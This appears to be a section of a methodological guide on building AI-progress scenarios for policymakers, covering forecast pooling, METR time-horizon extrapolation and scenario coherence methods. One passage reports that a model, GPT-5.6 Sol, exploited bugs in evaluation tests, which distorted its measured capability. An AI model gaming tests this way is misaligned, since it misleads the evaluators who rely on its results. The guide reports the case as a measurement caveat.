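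Teams need to keep participants from using language models to write their private answers. Kieslich and colleagues were already trying to discourage this in 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues later ran a small crowdsourced pilot with three requests to compare human answers with models' answers, but did not use the results because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions. A team that pays the public for scenarios today may want to collect them in person and on paper.

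## Setting the range of speeds and dates

Once a team has its panel's private answers, it has to turn them into a few trajectories. These should cover the range from the earliest and fastest progress an informed person would defend to the latest and slowest.

### Averaging chances instead of dates

If half of a labour ministry's panel expects AI that can do most remote work to arrive around 2029, and the other half expects it around 2050, the average is about 2039, a date that neither half predicts.

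The team can keep both views by averaging probabilities instead. For each year, it takes the chance that each half gives of the system existing by then, and averages the two. These figures are illustrative:

| By the end of | Early half | Late half | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2029 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2033 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2039 | 96% | 24% | 60% |
| 2050 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
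| 2065 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The pool's low point (10%) is 2027, its middle point (50%) is 2033 and its high point (90%) is 2065. The low point comes entirely from the early half and the high point depends on the late half, so the range reflects both views. If the team wants each half's central date, it can use the 25% and 75% points, which fall on 2029 and 2050.

The middle point is the least reliable because it lies in the gap between the two groups and depends heavily on how many members of each came. It would be about 2032 with twelve early members and eight late ones, but about 2037 with eight early and twelve late, even though nobody had changed their mind. Survey medians can have the same weakness. If enough members think the system may never arrive, the pooled probability won't reach 90%, and the high point becomes "not within the period".

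### A worked example to the end of 2030

A trajectory needs a speed as well as a date when AI reaches a given threshold. Speed is usually measured using METR's time horizon at 50% success. To estimate it, METR gives AI systems tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took.

The OECD's seven-month doubling time matches the trend from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons in January 2026 with more tasks, it found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months.

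The best system of February 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The end of 2030 is 58 months later, so if the horizon doubles every d months, it will then be:

12 × 2^(58/d) hours

The last column assumes a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2030 | In one person's working time |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 12 hours | A day and a half |
| 12 months | about 340 hours | Two months |
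| 7 months | about 3,700 hours | Nearly two years |
| 4 months | about 280,000 hours | 140 years |

The two fastest rows differ by a factor of about 75, although they come from the same series of measurements over different periods. A team that took one of them as its central case and added a small margin on either side would leave out the other.

Even specialists can set this kind of range too narrowly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes her early 2026 forecast of the longest measured AI time horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. The longest measured horizon was about five hours when she made the forecast and about 12 a month later. One more doubling in the rest of the year would take it to her median.

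### What the hours leave out

METR publishes its results in a tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Every row of the table except the first is far above that limit. The 3,700-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation beyond the range anyone has tested, so a scenario should describe in words what the system can do.

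The warning reflects a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January suite had 31 long tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports.

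Cheating can also distort a model's measured time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that used these exploits.

The kind of task may matter more than any of this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, the time horizon for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas will be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. A bank that needs 90% of its payments to go through would learn little from the 50% figure.

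AI's time horizons are much shorter on work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster.

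A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, real work would reach any given level 20 months after the benchmark did, and at seven months, almost three years after. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026.

OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress at lower success rates. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in the latest data. On tasks lasting four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents now do better on these longer tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. This suggests that the length of task they can complete at a given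 success rate has doubled at least once in well under a year, although OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

A team should therefore vary the starting point as well as the speed. With a seven-month doubling time, Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026 becomes about 38 hours at the end of 2030, roughly one working week. The same doubling time gave nearly two years in the table above, from a different starting point.

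### How the OECD bent the curve

The OECD's extrapolations let the doubling time itself change. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take:

T = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months

In Progress Slows, r is 1.3, and in Progress Accelerates it is 0.9. If the first doubling from the 12-hour starting point takes seven months, Progress Slows gives about 330 hours at the end of 2030, almost the same as a steady doubling every 12 months would give. Progress Accelerates gives 1.3 million hours, or about 650 years of work.

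When r is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into d/(1 − r) months, which is 70 months here, so the formula reaches an infinite horizon in December 2031. We can't conclude anything about AI from that date, because any curve built this way reaches infinity on some finite date.

Hobbs and colleagues stopped their curves at one month because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. Their month is a calendar month counted around the clock, which is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. An employee would need more than four months to work that many hours. Their 24 days for Progress Continues are likewise 576 hours, or about 14 working weeks. A labour ministry that read them as eight-hour days would underestimate the figure by a factor of three.

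They describe the 10% acceleration as relatively arbitrary, and they show that changing it can move their fastest scenario within a ten-year range. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it could arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, by 2037.

Software is only one of the seven kinds of task extrapolated. The best systems could handle computer-use tasks of 1.8 minutes, a length that was doubling every four months, and drives of 93 minutes, a length that was doubling every 20 months. After five more years at those rates, they would be able to handle computer-use tasks of about 980 hours and drives of about 12 hours. A transport ministry and a tax office therefore need to assume different speeds of progress, even if they use the same scenario.

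### Changing the model

A team that varies only the growth rate assumes that the same process drives progress in every scenario. It can test that assumption by basing at least one scenario on a model in which a different process drives progress.

Limits on inputs are one such driver. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this growth can continue until about 2030, when a single training run might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all the data centres in the United States at the time of the estimate. Data could also run short, since the web grows more slowly than training sets.

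Limits on computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, may slow progress sooner. Developers had been increasing this computing power about tenfold a year, but once it makes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that this limit will return growth to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

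If the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, it reaches about 7,900 hours, or four working years, at the end of 2030. Without the slowdown, it reaches 140 working years by the same date.

Historical comparison starts from how long similar trends have lasted, as in the OECD's examples of aircraft and computer chips. Such cases can't show when AI progress might plateau, but they are a reason to include a plateau in the scenarios even when every current trend points upwards.

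### When AI speeds up AI research

In a third kind of model, AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The best-known is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It tracks effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). As AI improves in the model, it takes over more of the programming at AI companies. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

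The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had cut their estimates of the METR doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. The model changed little over those three months, but the new inputs moved the dates about a year and a half earlier.

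By its next update, in August, the AI Futures Project had become less happy with time horizons as an input, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

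months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time, D, of five months. At that rate, uplift would reach the target in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, in the spring of 2028.

Even two much more cautious inputs together don't delay the Automated Coder to 2040. If the present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and the doubling time is ten months, the formula gives 89 months, or early 2034. The formula assumes that uplift keeps doubling until it reaches the target, so a team that wants a later date has to drop that assumption.

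Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines their results in a mixture, much like the pooled panel above. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group concedes that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

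Another member, Brendan Halstead, widened the model's forecast by hand. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, given everything the model leaves out, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of a date after January 2035. A scenario team can adjust any model's forecast in the same way.

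The late end of the date range may need to be extended more than the early end. The AI Futures Project points out that computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years. If the milestone isn't reached during the period of fast growth, each further step toward it will take longer.

FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. Purely as an illustration, tripling Kokotajlo's 21 months would move the date from spring 2028 to the end of 2031.

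The project's dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. In the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence arrives in 2040 only because the American and Chinese governments delay it. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. A team collecting late dates for its range therefore shouldn't count 2040 as a forecast of slow progress.

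There is now some evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

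Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. If AI is causing the speed-up, it can build on itself, but if spending is the cause, it will probably fade when investors stop adding more money. The evidence supports including both trajectories.

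### Different paths to the same year

Trajectories can also differ in shape. Here are four illustrative paths from the same 12 hours in February 2026:

| Path | Rule | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Doubles every 7 months | 350 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Early plateau | Doubles every 4 months until the end of 2027, then stops | 540 hours | 540 hours |
| Plateau, then breakthrough | Doubles every 4 months through 2026, stops for two years, then resumes | 70 hours | 4,300 hours |
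| Acceleration | First doubling takes 12 months, each later one 15% less | 130 hours | 3,000 hours |

Three of the paths end within a factor of 1.5 of one another, but two years earlier the highest of the three was five times the lowest. The early-plateau path is above all the others at the end of 2028 and far below them at the end of 2030.

On the path where a plateau is followed by a breakthrough, a minister reviewing a retraining scheme in January 2029 would have seen AI barely improve for two years, and she might well close the scheme just before the fastest change began. On the early plateau path, she might expand it to prepare for widespread automation that never comes. A set of scenarios with only slow, medium and fast steady growth would not reveal either mistake.

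### When an extreme belongs in the range

One test is to include an extreme if it starts from current measurements, someone can name a cause for it, and an informed person answering in private gives it at least a 5% chance. This is stricter than the OECD's test, which allows anything the evidence can't rule out.

The 5% figure is a convention, and high stakes can justify a lower one. If preparing for a future costs £20 million and being unprepared would cost £1 billion, preparing is worthwhile when that future has more than a 2% chance of happening, assuming preparation would prevent the whole loss. A ministry planning something expensive and hard to reverse, such as a power grid, should include less likely extremes in its range than one designing a training course.

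A scenario in which the Automated Coder has not arrived by January 2035 passes easily, because even Halstead, who expects AI to improve quickly, gives it a 20% chance. A scenario in which the horizon becomes infinite in December 2031 fails, because it is derived from a formula, with no cause to explain it.

It is harder to decide whether to include the 280,000-hour horizon, which would take 14.5 doublings in a row at four months each. AI that automates AI research could cause this growth, and the estimated limits on computing power don't rule it out before 2030. But reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, so the figure is more believable for tasks with automated tests than for those that require judgement. A team could use it for software tasks that can be tested automatically and, in the same scenario, use a much shorter horizon for work such as choosing a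 research direction.

### When to retire a scenario

Events can overtake a scenario before its date arrives. A team should retire a scenario when a result on the scenario's own measure passes the level that defines it by more than the likely error. If the result is as contested as METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team should wait for a result from a second model or a second test.

The four-hour horizon in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario already meets this rule. Agents still fail more than half the time, though, on OpenAI's own research tasks of two to four hours. The scenario is out of date on benchmarks, but it may still be right that AI needs a lot of human help with real work.

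When a scenario expires, usually a number in it is out of date, and the idea behind it can still be used. The OECD's stall could become a scenario in which AI improves until the end of 2027 and then stops at whatever level it has reached. If a team instead deletes its slowest scenario each time AI surpasses it, the set will have no slow scenarios left after a few updates, even though nobody decided that a stall had become impossible. The replacement should therefore fill the same place in the range.

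A fast scenario becomes outdated when the events it describes don't happen on time. The AI Futures Project regularly compares events with *AI 2027*. In its August update, it estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. It judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 to be less accurate, because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects as described.

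If progress runs at 75% of the pace a scenario assumes, an event set 24 months after the start would come after 32 months. A team can keep using a fast scenario by pushing back its dates, but it needs a limit, or slow progress could never rule the scenario out. For example, it could retire the scenario if progress runs at less than half the expected pace in two reviews in a row. The team should choose this limit when writing the scenario, before anyone has a reason to defend it.

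## Combining AI progress with other uncertainties

A trajectory for AI progress specifies only a small part of a scenario. A labour ministry that assumes early, fast progress still has to decide whether employers use the technology, whether the major powers cooperate and who owns the leading systems. A team can combine these uncertainties in a simple grid, or use more demanding methods that handle many factors at once. Those methods cover more possible futures, but they also give the team more chances to discard one just because it looks strange.

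### The two-axis grid

The simplest method is to choose two critical uncertainties, give each two opposite outcomes, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does this with the speed of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce, drawing on the views of chief strategy officers and other experts. The Forum describes the four results in *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*:

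| | Many workers have the skills | Few workers have the skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances exponentially | Supercharged Progress: many jobs disappear, but new occupations grow fast | The Age of Displacement: businesses automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment spikes |
| AI advances gradually | Co-Pilot Economy: an AI bubble bursts, and firms mostly use AI to help their staff | Stalled Progress: productivity gains are uneven, and mainly routine jobs go |

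A busy reader can remember this grid. An education minister can also compare the two scenarios in the top row, which differ on only one axis, to see how much a skilled workforce helps if AI advances quickly. The grid also protects unfamiliar futures to some extent, because the team has to fill all four boxes and so can't drop Supercharged Progress for being too hopeful.

The drawback is that each box in the grid allows only one outcome for every other uncertainty. In both of the World Economic Forum's fast scenarios, businesses rush to automate and oversight lags behind, while in both gradual ones, businesses use AI more cautiously. The pace of adoption therefore matches the pace of AI progress throughout the grid, so a ministry can't use the grid to test a plan for a future in which AI advances quickly but most firms adopt it slowly.

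The scenarios also depend on which two uncertainties the team picks as axes. The six uncertainties in the British set of 2026 could produce 15 grids of four scenarios each. With two outcomes per uncertainty, the six have 64 combinations, and any one grid shows four of them.

The two axes should also be independent. If AI improves so fast that every training course is out of date within months, fast progress will itself leave workers unprepared. Supercharged Progress would then be much less likely than The Age of Displacement, although their boxes in the grid are the same size.

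### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis removes the limit of two factors. The team lists its factors, defines two or more states for each, and takes every pair of states in turn, asking whether both could be true in the same world. It then deletes every combination that contains an incompatible pair. For n factors with v states each, the counts are:

combinations = vⁿ

pair judgements = v² × n(n − 1)/2

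| Factors | States of each | Combinations | Pair judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |

The top row matches the first British set, and the middle row matches the think tank's nine yes-or-no questions. The first British set has only 32 combinations, so a team could read them all in less time than it takes to judge the 40 pairs. Judging pairs saves time on larger problems. If a team used all five points of the scale for each of the six British uncertainties of 2026, reading the combinations at one a minute would take 260 hours, while judging the pairs at two minutes each would take 12.5 hours.

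Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains how to run the check. For each pair of factors, a facilitator with no stake in the result asks whether one directly limits the other. If so, the group goes through the pairs of states one by one; otherwise, it leaves that part of the table blank.

The word "directly" matters because groups can easily count the same obstacle twice. Suppose scarce chips hold back AI capability, and low capability holds back adoption. If a group also rules out scarce chips with high adoption, it treats an indirect link as a direct one. It then excludes the future in which chips are scarce and firms widely use older, cheaper models.

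The check also exposes vague definitions, which is why Ritchey calls it a "garbage detector." For example, two officials might disagree about whether high adoption can coexist with strong public distrust. One may be counting people whose employers make them use AI, while the other counts only people who choose to. The group would then have to redefine adoption or split it into two factors before continuing.

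Checking states only in pairs can miss a contradiction among three of them. A government might be able to afford any two of a national computing centre, free retraining for everyone and a large tax cut, but not all three. A check of pairs would accept all three together. The Centre for Future Generations dealt with this by rejecting some triples of answers as well as pairs.

### How much one deletion removes

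If one factor has v₁ states and another has v₂, ruling out one pair of states removes 1/(v₁ × v₂) of all combinations. That is 1 in 25 when each factor has five states and 1 in 4 when each has two, or 8 of the 32 combinations in the British case.

When each factor has only a few states, ruling out a combination of states can exclude plausible scenarios along with implausible ones. "High capability with low adoption" could mean that AI outperforms every surgeon but no hospital will use it, which is hard to believe. It could also mean that AI does most office tasks well but only a third of firms use it for anything important. A group that considers only the surgery scenario may rule out the combination, and so exclude the office scenario too.

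The problem is worse when factors run from low to high because, as Ritchey describes, groups tend to rule out pairs that combine opposite extremes. The remaining pairs run from low with low to high with high. In AI scenarios, that would mean a range from weak systems in little use to powerful systems in wide use. If the same thing happens with several pairs of factors, the remaining combinations run from low on everything to high on everything, and a team that started with 15,625 combinations could end up with only slow, medium and fast scenarios.

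Some reduction is necessary, and Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that the check can shrink a typical field by 90% or even 99%. But he notes in the earlier paper that models of the distant future often keep a large share of their combinations, because few people can confidently exclude much that far ahead. A team that deletes 99% of its combinations for 2035 is therefore claiming to know a great deal about that year. The British office kept 13 of its 32 combinations, or about 41%.

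### Cross-impact balance analysis

Morphological analysis records only whether two states can coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis also records whether one state influences the other, and how strongly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets. Others have since applied it widely, and the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes its use in a model of how global systems affect one another.

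The case for a formal method is that people can't keep track of so many influences. Weimer-Jehle (2023) points out in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* that ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, about half of which usually matter. If each factor has three states, there are about 59,000 combinations. A group that builds scenarios by discussion will find a few plausible combinations and never look at the rest.

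In this method, experts score how strongly each state of a factor promotes or hinders each state of the others, often from −3 to +3. The team then takes a combination and adds up the scores that its states give to every possible state of each factor. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, states the rule for keeping it:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and every state l

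Here z is the combination, zⱼ is the state it gives to factor j, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j. In words, a combination is consistent if the states of the other factors support each of its states at least as strongly as any alternative.

Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions, and each of them can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. The method can therefore reveal connections that none of the experts entered.

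Here is a smaller example for AI, with invented scores. The factors are capability (slow or fast), cooperation between countries (low or high) and adoption (low or high). Each number shows how strongly the state on the left pushes towards the outcome at the top. The opposite outcome gets the same number with the opposite sign, so the two sum to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends.

| | Fast capability | High cooperation | High adoption |
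|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | | +1 | −2 |
| Fast capability | | −2 | +2 |
| Low cooperation | +1 | | +1 |
| High cooperation | −1 | | −1 |
| Low adoption | −2 | +1 | |
| High adoption | +1 | −1 | |

Each score should have a reason. Fast progress gets −2 for cooperation because states that fear falling behind don't want to sign agreements. Low adoption gets −2 for capability because developers with few customers have less money to spend on research.

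The team can now test all eight combinations. A positive total favours the outcome at the top of the column, and a negative total favours its opposite.

| Capability, cooperation, adoption | Fast capability | High cooperation | High adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, low, low | −1 | +2 | −1 | Fails on cooperation |
| Slow, low, high | +2 | 0 | −1 | Fails on capability and adoption |
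| Slow, high, low | −3 | +2 | −3 | Survives |
| Slow, high, high | 0 | 0 | −3 | Fails on adoption |
| Fast, low, low | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails on capability and adoption |
| Fast, low, high | +2 | −3 | +3 | Survives |
| Fast, high, low | −3 | −1 | +1 | Fails on all three |
| Fast, high, high | 0 | −3 | +1 | Fails on cooperation |

One of the two remaining scenarios is a calm world in which AI improves slowly, few firms depend on it and states agree easily. In the other, AI improves quickly, firms adopt it and states race one another. Both are believable, and the conditions in each reinforce one another.

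The two scenarios are also opposites on all three factors. If a retraining scheme works in the calm world and fails in the race, a minister can't tell whether capability, cooperation or adoption made the difference. The team started with three uncertainties but has ended up with something like a single scale from calm to turbulent. Weimer-Jehle calls such a result a bipolar portfolio and discusses its causes in his book.

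### When one score decides

Suppose a second expert agrees with eleven of the twelve scores but thinks fast progress would frighten governments into signing a treaty. She changes its effect on cooperation from −2 to +2. In the fast, high, high combination, the total for high cooperation rises from −3 to +1. The total for fast capability is 0, and the rule allows ties, so the combination passes. The fast, low, high combination now fails because its total for high cooperation also rises to +1. The calm world still passes.

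| Effect of fast progress on cooperation | Surviving combinations with fast progress |
|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | Fast, low, high |
| +1 | Fast, low, high and fast, high, high |
| +2 or +3 | Fast, high, high |

One disputed number therefore determines whether a government plans for an AI race or an AI treaty. Nobody can look it up, because no state has experienced AI progress this fast. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts mostly expected fragmented governance, which supports a negative score. But fast progress could cause a serious accident, which most of them saw as the most likely trigger for change.

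A coherence check can thus delete unfamiliar futures along with impossible ones. Fast progress, a working treaty and wide adoption do not contradict one another. The original scores exclude this combination because an expert judged that states tend to behave otherwise. Experts base such judgements on the past, so a future unlike anything in the past will tend to score badly even if it is possible.

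The method also tests whether a combination can last, which is stricter than testing whether it can happen. Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure that updates an inconsistent combination by switching each badly supported state to the one that the other states best support. With the original scores, this turns "fast, high, high" into "fast, low, high" in one step, as if the treaty had collapsed. But a treaty that holds from 2029 to 2032 and then collapses would still be in force in 2030, and a government would need to know what to do while it lasted. Instability is therefore a weak reason to delete a combination from a scenario set with a near date.

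Discussion alone is not necessarily safer. A group may never think of the combination that a formal method would delete, and formal methods can also find futures that a group has overlooked. Weimer-Jehle's book includes an application of the method to the UN climate panel's 40 emissions scenarios, which showed that a type of very carbon-intensive future was underrepresented among them.

### The link between capability and adoption

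The Government Office for Science made a judgement of this kind when it assumed, as it acknowledges, that higher capability leads to higher adoption. It reasons that more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. Its scores follow the same pattern. The three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or 5 score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption, while the two with a capability score of 1 score 1 and 3.

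This is reasonable as an average tendency. But the office accepts that adoption could lag because of legal and organisational barriers, or because of shortages of the computing power and energy that widespread use would need. Fewer people would then lose their jobs than one would expect from the systems' capabilities alone.

Other choices make it even harder to include a future in which powerful AI is in limited use. Even the lowest adoption score in the British scenarios represents widespread use, because AI was already widely used when the office wrote the scale. The office also says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads governments to intervene, but it treats such intervention as outside the scenarios. For the British government, this follows from the rule against including British policy, which therefore excludes one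 of the most obvious ways that powerful AI could end up in limited use in Britain.

The invented scores rest on the same assumption, and the futures it excludes can be hard to notice. Two scores each rule out any future with fast progress and low adoption: fast progress promotes adoption (+2), and low adoption reduces funding for progress (−2). Changing only one of them leaves the other in place, so the usual way to test a model, changing one number at a time, would never restore such a future.

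Both scores could be wrong at once. Defence ministries might pay for research that the market won't, so low adoption would slow progress only a little (−1). Very capable systems might also alarm insurers and regulators, so fast progress would slightly discourage adoption (−1). With both changes, the two original survivors remain, and fast, low, low joins them because of two ties. A team could then write a scenario in which AI outperforms most professionals but banks and hospitals still aren't allowed to rely on it.

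### Keeping surprising futures in the set

A team can avoid many of these losses by separating what is impossible from what is only unlikely. Ritchey notes that early users of morphological analysis, who worked by hand, marked each pair as either possible or impossible. He adds a middle mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched, and an optional flag for wild cards. He also distinguishes objections based on logic, on experience and on values. For AI scenarios, that could work as follows:

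| Objection | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | One company controls all advanced AI, and a dozen companies compete at the frontier | Deletes the pair |
| Experience | AI progress is very fast, and the major powers keep a treaty | Marks the pair as unlikely and keeps it |
| Values | AI makes most people poorer, and the government does nothing | Keeps the pair |

Some objections from experience, such as those based on physics, are strong enough to justify deletion. For example, no country in 2030 will run data centres on electricity it can't generate or import. Objections based on values belong in Ritchey's work because many of his models help organisations choose their own policies. An organisation can refuse a policy it finds unacceptable, but it can't rule out a future on those grounds.

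Giving pairs the middle mark instead of deleting them can preserve a large part of the range. Six factors with two states each make 64 combinations. Suppose the team objects to three pairs of states that share no factors. Deleting all three pairs leaves 64 × (3/4)³, or 27 combinations. If only one pair is a logical contradiction and the team deletes just that one, 48 remain. The extra 21 make it harder to choose a final handful, but the team can make that choice later and on other grounds.

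Another remedy is to have groups that disagree each score the whole table. The team runs the check once for each group and keeps every combination that passes for at least one group. In the example, the original expert and the one who expects a treaty would together contribute three futures: the calm world, the race and the treaty.

Averaging the experts' scores would lose the breadth gained by consulting a second expert. The average of −2 and +2 is 0, which leaves only the calm world and the race, the same result as using the first expert's score alone. Weimer-Jehle describes several ways to handle disagreement, including adding the experts' tables together and evaluating them individually or in groups. A team that wants breadth should keep the tables separate, at least until it has seen which scenarios each one produces.

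The groups should disagree about causes. If one group expects AI to automate research in 2028 and another expects it in 2035, they may still fill in the table identically, because the scores contain no dates. The sceptics and the concerned researchers in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would probably be a better choice, since they disagreed about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

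Filling in a large table takes experts a long time, so some teams will want to use language models instead. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines simulated panels with cross-impact balance analysis. Different models tend to give similar answers, so simulated rivals may not differ enough for a team that wants rival scores. The team could test this by having the models and two human groups score the same 20 influences. If the models' scores differ much less than the human groups' scores, the team should use the models only for a first draft.

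The same paper adds shocks to the scores to test whether consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from what the panel described. A team can do something similar by hand if it fixes one state and checks which combinations of the others are consistent with it. Suppose a serious accident has forced the major powers to cooperate, regardless of the scores for cooperation. Under the original scores, slow progress with low adoption and fast progress with high adoption are then both consistent. The treaty world that the check deleted is therefore coherent if something outside the model brings about the treaty. Weimer-Jehle's book calls such futures surprise-driven scenarios.

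Whichever method a team uses, it should keep a record of what it deletes. Ritchey advises writing down the reason for each judgement at the time, unless the reason is obvious, because people soon forget or confuse their reasons. He expects clients to challenge the pairs a group allowed as well as those it ruled out, so the group should give an example of how any doubtful pair it keeps could come about.

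A useful entry might read: "We deleted the pairing of fast progress with high cooperation. The objection, which is based on experience, is that rivals will not slow down. Two of nine people disagreed. We should reconsider if the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres. This deletion removes 8 of 32 combinations." The team should also count how many of those eight this deletion alone removes. If the number is high, a single opinion has excluded a large part of the range, and the team should look for someone who disagrees with it before continuing.

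## Choosing a few scenarios out of many

After a coherence check, a team may still have dozens of combinations, and a minister will read only about five. The British office had experts vote on which to keep. A team can also choose the combinations that differ most from one another, or the ones in which its policy fails. These methods favour different futures, so at this stage a team can lose much of the breadth it worked for earlier.

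### Measuring how far apart scenarios are

To choose by difference, the team scores every scenario on every uncertainty, as the Government Office for Science did on its scale from 1 to 5. The distance between two scenarios, a and b, is the sum of the differences between their scores:

d(a, b) = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

With six uncertainties, the distance between two scenarios runs from 0 if they are identical to 24 if they are complete opposites. The team then looks for the set that maximises the smallest distance between any two of its scenarios, which mathematicians call a max-min rule.

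Maximising the average distance between scenarios works badly because it can select duplicates. The highest average that any five scenarios can reach on these scales is 14.4. One set that reaches this average has three copies of one scenario and two of its exact opposite, so it contains only two different futures. The max-min rule would exclude this set because its closest pair is 0 apart.

The office published scores for its 2026 scenarios but no distances. Applying the formula to those scores, with equal weight for each uncertainty, gives these figures:

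| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

The scenarios are 11.6 apart on average, about 80% of the highest possible average, so the set does well on this measure. The closest pair, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, is 8 apart. Five scenarios scored only with 1s and 5s can all be at least 12 apart, but such sets often include odd combinations, such as weak, little-used AI that replaces large numbers of workers.

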